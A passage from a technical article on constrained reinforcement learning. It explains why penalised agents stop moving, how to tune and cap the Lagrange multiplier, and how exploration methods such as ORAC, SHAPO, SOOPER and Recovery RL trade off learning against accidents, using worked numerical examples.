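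τ log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β).

R and C are the return and cost of an episode, E is the average over the batch, and τ and β are settings. The first term gives more weight to episodes whose return minus the penalty is high, and the last term keeps λ from changing abruptly.

If the agent stands still and every episode has zero cost, c is zero and the first term no longer depends on λ. The rest, λd + λ²/(2β), is smallest at λ = 0, even when the limit is zero. The formula therefore removes the penalty from a motionless agent at the next calculation, which neither the plain rule nor PID can do under a zero limit. The agent would still have to learn to move. Yu and colleagues did not test a zero limit.

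The penalty can begin before the agent reaches the limit. If every episode has the same cost c and the limit is d, the best λ is β(2c − d), so the penalty starts once c passes half the limit. With a limit of 25 and β = 0.1, λ is 0 at a cost of 12.5 and 2.5 at a cost of 25. Starting early could make agents too cautious, but the measured returns show little sign of this. The simulated Ant's return was 3,200 with the new rule and 3,206 with the plain one, while the new rule cut the share of updates over the limit from 38.7% to 6.7%. On HASARD, the new rule had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit in all 18 settings, although Yu and colleagues took the results for the other methods from archived runs.

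On the Ant task, λ changed by an average of 0.087 per update, more than 11 times as much as under the plain rule. These changes evidently did not reduce returns, although larger swings in λ did in experiments by Stooke and colleagues.

### Capping λ

A designer can also set a maximum for λ. In the room example, a cap of 20 would keep the detour better than staying put, even after many early collisions. But the right cap depends on the task. With a cap of 4, the robot would always prefer the direct route and would exceed a limit of 0.1.

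In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) chose their caps on the multiplier λ by measuring returns. Their agents adapt to a new task by taking a record of their recent experience as input, while their network weights stay fixed. λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and it changes between episodes according to the measured cost. They tried fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks and set the cap at the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned without a penalty. The caps were 1 for a grid world, 10 for the Car robot and HalfCheetah, and 30 for the Point robot and Ant.

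A test like this catches values of λ that make a trained agent give up, but it may not protect an agent early in training, which can give up at a much lower λ. The 75% threshold can also be too strict. For example, the room robot's detour earns 2.1 points, which is 58% of the 3.6 points its direct route earns. The rule would keep λ at or below 5, which is too low to make the detour clearly better, so the robot might never learn to meet its limit.

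### What to log and what to change first

A practitioner whose agent has stopped moving can go through these steps in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Log λ, the cost, the return and the number of episodes with a real attempt at the task after every update. Log the reward's share, 1/(1 + λ), if the code divides by 1 + λ.
2. If λ is high, calculate λ/(ηd), the number of updates that the plain rule needs to bring it to zero while the agent stands still. If training will end first, lower λ by hand or loosen the limit early in training. With a limit of zero, waiting never helps.
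3. Check the starting value of λ and the optimiser that updates it. Restart with a lower value if the agent stopped before it had learned anything.
4. If λ and the cost keep oscillating, add a proportional term. A larger step size for λ can also damp the oscillations, but it may lower the return. Before tuning either, put the reward and cost gradients on the same scale. Stooke and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards by 10 otherwise had the same effect as dividing all the gains by 10.
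5. If λ still climbs to a level at which a competent policy would give up, cap it, and check that the agent can meet the limit under the cap.
6. If λ has been close to zero for many updates and the agent still makes no attempts, leave the multiplier alone. The penalty has gone, and the agent needs some other way to discover that moving pays.

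## Can exploration get the agent moving without more accidents?

When an agent stays still even though its penalty has fallen to zero, designers can encourage it to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. Whether this causes more accidents depends largely on why the agent stopped. A few attempts may be enough to correct an agent that overestimates the danger, but one that lacks the skill to move safely will have accidents while it practises, unless it can practise where accidents do no harm.

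### The size of an exploration bonus

An exploration bonus is extra reward for visiting unfamiliar situations or trying uncertain actions. The novice described earlier earns 10 points for a success and loses 100 for a failure, so at a failure rate of p, it needs a bonus of more than 110p − 10 points per attempt to make trying worthwhile. The bonus must exceed 45 points when p is 0.5, 17.5 when p is 0.25, and 3.75 when p is 0.125. Once p drops below 0.091, trying is worthwhile without a bonus.

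Suppose the failure rate starts at 0.5 and practice halves it every 100 attempts. After n attempts it is 0.5 × 2^(−n/100), which reaches 0.091 after about 246 attempts. Adding up the failure rates over those attempts gives about 59 expected failures. The bonus doesn't make any of these attempts safer. The novice would have had the same 59 expected failures if the designer had instead lowered the accident penalty far enough to keep it practising.

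Designers often make the bonus shrink with experience, for instance in proportion to 1/√n. A bonus of 100 points for the first attempt would then be 41 for the sixth, when the novice needs 43, so it would give up after five attempts. For the agent to keep trying through all 246 attempts, the bonus would have to start at about 206 points. Even a large bonus doesn't help if the task is too dangerous. If the best possible policy still fails 20% of the time, an attempt is worth at best −12 points on average, and the agent will have accidents until the bonus fades and then stop trying again.

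The result is very different for a skilled agent that has been unlucky. Suppose its true failure rate is 2%, but it has failed one of its first two attempts. It estimates its failure rate at 50% and needs the same bonus as the novice to try again. If its estimate is a plain average over all attempts, ten clean attempts lower it to about 8%, which is low enough for the agent to continue without the bonus. The chance of any failure during those ten attempts is only about 18%.

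Optimism has a similar effect without a separate bonus. The agent estimates each action's value near the top of the plausible range instead of using its best guess. This raises the estimate for an unfamiliar action but hardly changes it for one the agent knows well.

### A cautious agent in a guarded maze

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses optimism to help the agent that took neither path through GuardedMaze, a maze from 2022 work by Greenberg and colleagues. The agent loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and earns 16 for reaching the goal. The short path crosses a cell that may have a guard, and the agent can't see whether the guard is there. Crossing that cell adds 2 to the cost if the guard is absent and 20 if the guard is present. The long path always has a cost of 4.

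The cost limit is 5, averaged over the worst 5% of episodes. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, but its worst 5% of episodes all cost 20, so only the long path meets the limit. The agent can get stuck taking neither path, which loses 32 points because it never reaches the goal, while the long path loses at most 16.

The researchers trained three algorithms ten times each, for 500,000 steps per run. The risk-neutral algorithm limits the average cost, and WCSAC limits the cost of the worst 5% of episodes. ORAC is WCSAC with optimistic exploration.

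| Guard present | Algorithm | Runs that learned the long path | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Risk-neutral | 0% | – |
| 15% | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% | Risk-neutral | 0% | – |
| 10% | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

The risk-neutral agent took the short path every time, as its limit allowed. The averages in the last column count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the failed runs, WCSAC needed about 180,000 steps and ORAC about 230,000 when the guard was present 15% of the time. At 10%, WCSAC needed about 250,000 and ORAC about 204,000. ORAC did not always learn faster, so its clear advantage was that fewer of its runs got stuck.

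The researchers inferred from WCSAC's behaviour that it overestimated the cost of the long path, but they did not test this directly. They also added a 1-point bonus in the upper right corner of the maze because agents in early experiments had not explored the long path enough, so optimism alone may not have been enough.

### How ORAC explores

During training, ORAC repeats these steps:

1. Train several critics on the same experience, each with different starting weights. Two predict reward, and between two and five predict cost. They tend to disagree about actions that the agent has rarely tried.
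2. Average the reward predictions and add a multiple of their standard deviation. Average the worst-case cost predictions and subtract a multiple of theirs.
3. If this optimistic cost is below the limit, reduce the multiplier λ by the difference, but not below zero. If it is above the limit, raise λ by the difference.
4. Shift the policy's usual action in the direction that increases the optimistic reward minus λ times the optimistic cost.
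5. Carry out the shifted action and store the result. The main policy then learns from it in WCSAC's usual cautious way.

The shift gets smaller during training and ends at zero.

In the maze, suppose two cost critics estimate the long path's cost at 6 and 10. Their average is 8, which is over the limit, so a cautious agent avoids the path. The standard deviation is 2, and ORAC subtracts twice that amount, which gives an optimistic estimate of 4. The agent now has a reason to try the path. On the short path, both critics will predict a worst-case cost close to 20 once they have trained on enough encounters with the guard. Their estimates will then be so close that subtracting twice the standard deviation barely lowers the result.

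This protection depends on the critics disagreeing when they are wrong. If both estimate 8 for the long path, the standard deviation is zero and ORAC is as cautious as WCSAC. If both underestimate a danger, the agent may walk into it.

### Results on larger tasks

The researchers also tested ORAC on two Safety Gym tasks and on CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent manages a building's energy use and keeps the building comfortable during power cuts. The worst-case cost in this table is the average over the worst half, quarter or 5% of episodes, depending on the setting. The limit was 10 for the Safety Gym tasks and 720 for CityLearn.

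| Task and setting | WCSAC: reward | WCSAC: worst-case cost | ORAC: reward | ORAC: worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst half | 33.8 | 8.7 | 34.2 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, worst quarter | 32.1 | 10.6 | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, worst half | 14.2 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, worst quarter | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, worst 5% | −1,417.6 | 699.7 | −1,299.3 | 702.8 |

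These gains are much smaller than in the maze, and most are well within the variation between runs. There was also less room for improvement. On PointGoal1, WCSAC's cautious agents had not frozen and were already earning nearly as much as the risk-neutral agent, which earned 35.1.

The costs come from evaluations of the trained policies, so they don't count accidents during exploration, which are what matter to someone training a real robot. The researchers say that ORAC aims only for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration.

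Changing the amount of optimism also affected the results on PointButton1. More optimism about reward slightly increased both reward and cost, while less optimism about cost raised the average final cost from 5.4 to 7.8. The researchers suggest that an agent may need some optimism to gather useful experience of uncertain situations. But they ran each alternative setting only four times, and the results varied a lot.

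### Learning only from the worst episodes

WCSAC considers worst cases only for cost and still learns from the rewards in all episodes. A method that learns only from the episodes with the lowest returns can miss the agent's successes. Suppose the novice runs 100 episodes, learns from the worst five, and scores −100 for each failure. If it cuts its failures from 50 to 40, the worst five are still all failures, so the improvement doesn't show up in the data. Successes enter the data only when the agent fails fewer than five times. Parking scores 0 in every episode, so its worst five episodes score higher than five failures.

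One remedy is to train on all the episodes at first and gradually narrow the selection to the worst ones. Early on, going from 50 failures to 40 raises the average score by 11 points, so the agent gets a signal that it is improving. This gives it time to improve before the method concentrates on rare disasters, but it also means accepting more risk early in training.

The remedy helps the agent learn but doesn't change its final objective. The expert that fails in 2% of attempts averages −34 in its worst 5% of episodes, so parking is still the better policy under that objective. The expert would have to fail in fewer than about 0.45% of attempts to beat parking, compared with 9.1% when the average covers all episodes.

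### Better results from pessimism

Optimism is not the only approach that has produced good results. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, made policy updates more pessimistic, and this improved safety, reward or both on four simulated tasks. Their method first finds the small change ε to the policy's weights that would reduce the penalised return the most:

minimise gᵀε subject to ½εᵀHε ≤ δ.

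H and δ limit how far the action probabilities can change, as in CPO, and g is the gradient of the penalised return. The method then calculates a new gradient at these worse weights and uses it to update the original weights.

In a simplified case with one state and a bell-shaped distribution of actions, this makes the policy react more strongly to rare bad actions and less strongly to rare good ones. For example, when a change moves the mean by 0.1, an action three standard deviations from the mean has about 30% more effect on the update than usual if it turns out badly, and about 24% less if it turns out well.

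That looks likely to cause freezing, because an inactive agent needs to learn from its rare successes. But Mani and colleagues found improvements when they added the method to four existing algorithms, including CPO and PID control of the multiplier. They trained each combination five times. They measured cost over all of training on the two Safety Gym tasks and counted every fall on the two running tasks, so their results are more direct evidence about accidents during learning than ORAC's.

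Rewards may have been higher partly because fewer accidents interrupted learning. In a further test, the researchers trained simulated robots with no penalty for falling, but a fall ended the episode for two of them, Ant and Walker2d. With pessimistic updates, both fell less often, their episodes lasted longer and they learned faster. The method helped little with HalfCheetah, whose episodes don't end early.

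Mani and colleagues also argue that a fixed δ makes the agent less pessimistic at the start of training, when too much caution would suppress exploration. If every step counts as an independent observation, their formula gives the percentile of plausible performance on which the update concentrates as Φ(−√(2nδ)), where n is the number of steps and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With their most common setting, δ = 0.0001, this is the 44th percentile after 100 steps and the 8th after 10,000, a thousandth of a Safety Gym run. The less pessimistic phase would therefore be very short, although the researchers note that consecutive steps are not independent and that n probably overstates what the agent has learned. A schedule that kept the percentile fixed also beat the ordinary algorithm, so starting with less pessimism may not be essential.

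### Whether optimism and pessimism conflict

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether the guard is in the maze today, and more experience doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience and shrinks as the agent collects data. ORAC is cautious about aleatoric uncertainty but optimistic about epistemic uncertainty in its critics. SHAPO is pessimistic about epistemic uncertainty in the policy's weights.

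The two methods also act at different points, so the findings don't contradict each other. ORAC changes which actions the agent tries, while SHAPO changes how strongly the policy responds to the results. An agent could in principle try an uncertain path and then learn cautiously from what happened there.

ORAC and SHAPO may still support different approaches for an agent that has already frozen. ORAC did best in a maze where the ordinary agent often got stuck, but SHAPO's tests did not start with agents that had stopped attempting the task. Reducing the effect of rare successes might make such an agent slower to start again. Running SHAPO in GuardedMaze, with the guard present 10% of the time, would be a good test of this.

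### Exploring around a safe policy

If the designer already has a safe policy, the agent can begin with that and try something new only when it can afford the risk. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proved that this can keep every policy used in training within the cost limit, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants. The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and actions. The designer has to supply a policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the limit d. Before each episode, the algorithm takes these steps:

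1. Estimate the reward and cost of each action, and where it leads, from past episodes.
2. Add a safety margin to each cost estimate and an optimistic margin to each reward estimate. Both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state.
3. If the safe policy's estimated cost, including the margin, is at least halfway between c₀ and d, run the safe policy again.
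4. Otherwise, run the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose estimated cost, including the margin, is within d.

In the room example, suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode and the safe policy is to stay put, which causes no collisions. Suppose also that the estimated number of collisions per episode, including the margin, has fallen to 0.04 for staying put and is 1 for an untried crossing. The robot may then cross in one episode out of 16, because 15/16 × 0.04 + 1/16 × 1 = 0.1. As it gathers data on crossing, the margin shrinks and it can cross more often.

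The agent can therefore get moving even if its safe policy is to do nothing, but it may have to wait a long time. The bound on the number of episodes spent repeating the safe policy grows with 1/(d − c₀)² when the gap d − c₀ is small. With a limit of 0.1 collisions, a safe policy that causes 0.09 collisions instead of none makes the gap a tenth as large and the bound a hundred times higher. If the limit is zero, no policy can be strictly below it, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

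Zero violation also doesn't mean zero accidents, because the limit applies to expected cost. Under a limit of 0.02 accidents per episode, the novice from the bonus example would still fail about 59 times in its 246 attempts. The limit would only spread those attempts over about 2,950 episodes, or more with the safety margins.

Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for designers who know that a safe policy exists, and know its cost, but don't know the policy itself. The algorithm starts with a stricter limit and gradually relaxes it to the intended value. The agent may break the limit early on, but its total excess cost stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts. In this total, episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it.

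### A fallback policy for real robots

Robots rarely have a small, finite number of states, so later methods combine a safe policy with neural networks. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy that the designer trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Its method, SOOPER, also learns to predict the robot's motion and how uncertain those predictions are.

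At each step t, the robot carries out its new policy's proposed action only if

cost so far + γᵗ × Q < d.

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. The robot takes the action if Q is 12, because the estimated total is 22, but switches to the cautious policy if Q is 16, because the total would be 26.

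The new policy practises in a simulation built from the learned predictions, so it can try dangerous actions without damaging the robot. Whenever the cautious policy would take over, the simulated episode ends, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still have collected. The agent therefore learns to keep control when it can safely collect more.

A bonus for uncertain predictions encourages the agent to collect data in unfamiliar situations. Wendl and colleagues explain that without this bonus, the agent could miss the best policy. Its predictions may at first be too uncertain to show that this policy is safe, and if it only seeks reward among policies already known to be safe, it may never collect the missing data.

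Across five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training. It was then used to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five runs, the car earned about twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the limit on average.

The mathematical guarantee requires reliable uncertainty estimates and known bounds on how abruptly the motion, reward and cost can change. It also assumes that from every state, the cautious policy incurs no more cost than the best policy would. Stopping would violate this assumption in a crowd where people walk into a stationary robot. If the predictions stay uncertain, the cautious policy will keep taking over, and the robot will hardly move if that policy is to stop.

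### Expanding a safe area

A robot exploring unknown ground can start from a small area that it knows to be safe and extend it. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, do this on a grid where each cell has an unknown safety value. The robot needs safe starting cells, exact knowledge of where each action leads, and a constant L that limits how quickly safety can change with distance. It may enter a new cell if a cell already in the safe area satisfies

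lower estimate of its safety − L × distance ≥ required safety.

The new cell must also be reachable from the safe area, with a safe way back. The robot expands the area by measuring cells near the edge, starting with those whose safety is most uncertain.

In the experiments, L was 0.08. If a cell's lower estimate exceeds the required safety by 0.2, the robot can therefore infer from it that cells up to 2.5 grid widths away are safe. With a margin of only 0.05, it can't infer this even for the neighbouring cell. More measurements don't always help, because the estimate averages nearby cells and keeps an error allowance of 0.08 however much data the robot has. A robot can therefore stall in front of a narrow safe passage and never reach the ground beyond it.

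Murali and colleagues tested their method on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees were unsafe. The simulated rover never entered an unsafe cell with their method and entered one once with an older method. They report 1,979 safe states for their method and 674 for the older one, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the first number can't be a count of distinct cells. The average reward after exploration, 0.98 for their method and 0.57 for the older one, is better evidence that the rover found more useful ground. They acknowledge that their method expands the explored area cautiously and needs more iterations.

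### Recovery policies

Some designers have records of accidents but no safe policy. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses such records to train a critic that estimates the risk of a future accident, and also trains a recovery policy to lower that risk. A separate task policy pursues only the reward. If the critic estimates that the task policy's proposed action is too risky, the recovery policy acts instead.

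This arrangement can make a robot move back and forth without making progress. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a gap, and the recovery policy backs the robot away. If the training data includes only the action of backing away, the task policy never learns that its proposal led to no progress, and it may keep proposing the gap. The researchers therefore pair the result with the action the task policy proposed. Without this change, their robot rarely completed a task that involved lifting a block without toppling others.

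The Recovery RL paper compares methods by the ratio of successes to accidents, after adding 1 to each. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's, and on a real surgical robot it was about 3 times higher. This ratio can favor freezing, since a robot that never moves scores 1, while one with 50 successes and 100 accidents scores about 0.5. But on the block task, the version of Recovery RL that plans its recoveries with learned predictions had both the most successes and the fewest accidents.

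The method reduces accidents but doesn't rule them out. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when an accident happened, so the method had detected the danger but failed to avoid it. Collecting the records also requires accidents, although people can stage them under supervision. On the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. If the critic overestimates the risk, the recovery policy may keep intervening and the robot can still stall, because the method gives no bonus for testing whether an action rated as risky is actually dangerous.

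### When failures are the price of learning

A robot can start moving with few extra accidents if it already has the skill and only overestimates the danger. The agent on the island was close to this, because it could move reliably and a dry route existed. But the hand turning a pen still has to learn which movements make the pen slip, and it will probably drop some pens while learning.

If the designer can't tell which case applies, ten supervised attempts can help. An agent that fails 2% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at most once in ten attempts. For one that fails half the time, that chance is only about 1%. The second agent would fail about five times during the test, so the test is suitable only where someone can step in or the damage is minor.

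If the agent lacks the skill, the designer can reduce real accidents by having it practise in a simulator first. Suppose the novice makes its first 246 attempts there and the skill carries over fully to the real robot. It then avoids about 59 real failures, and if it keeps improving at the same rate, it will have only about 13 more, however long it practises. If the skill carries over only partly, the robot has to learn the rest through real failures, and a bonus or a cost limit can change only how soon those failures happen.
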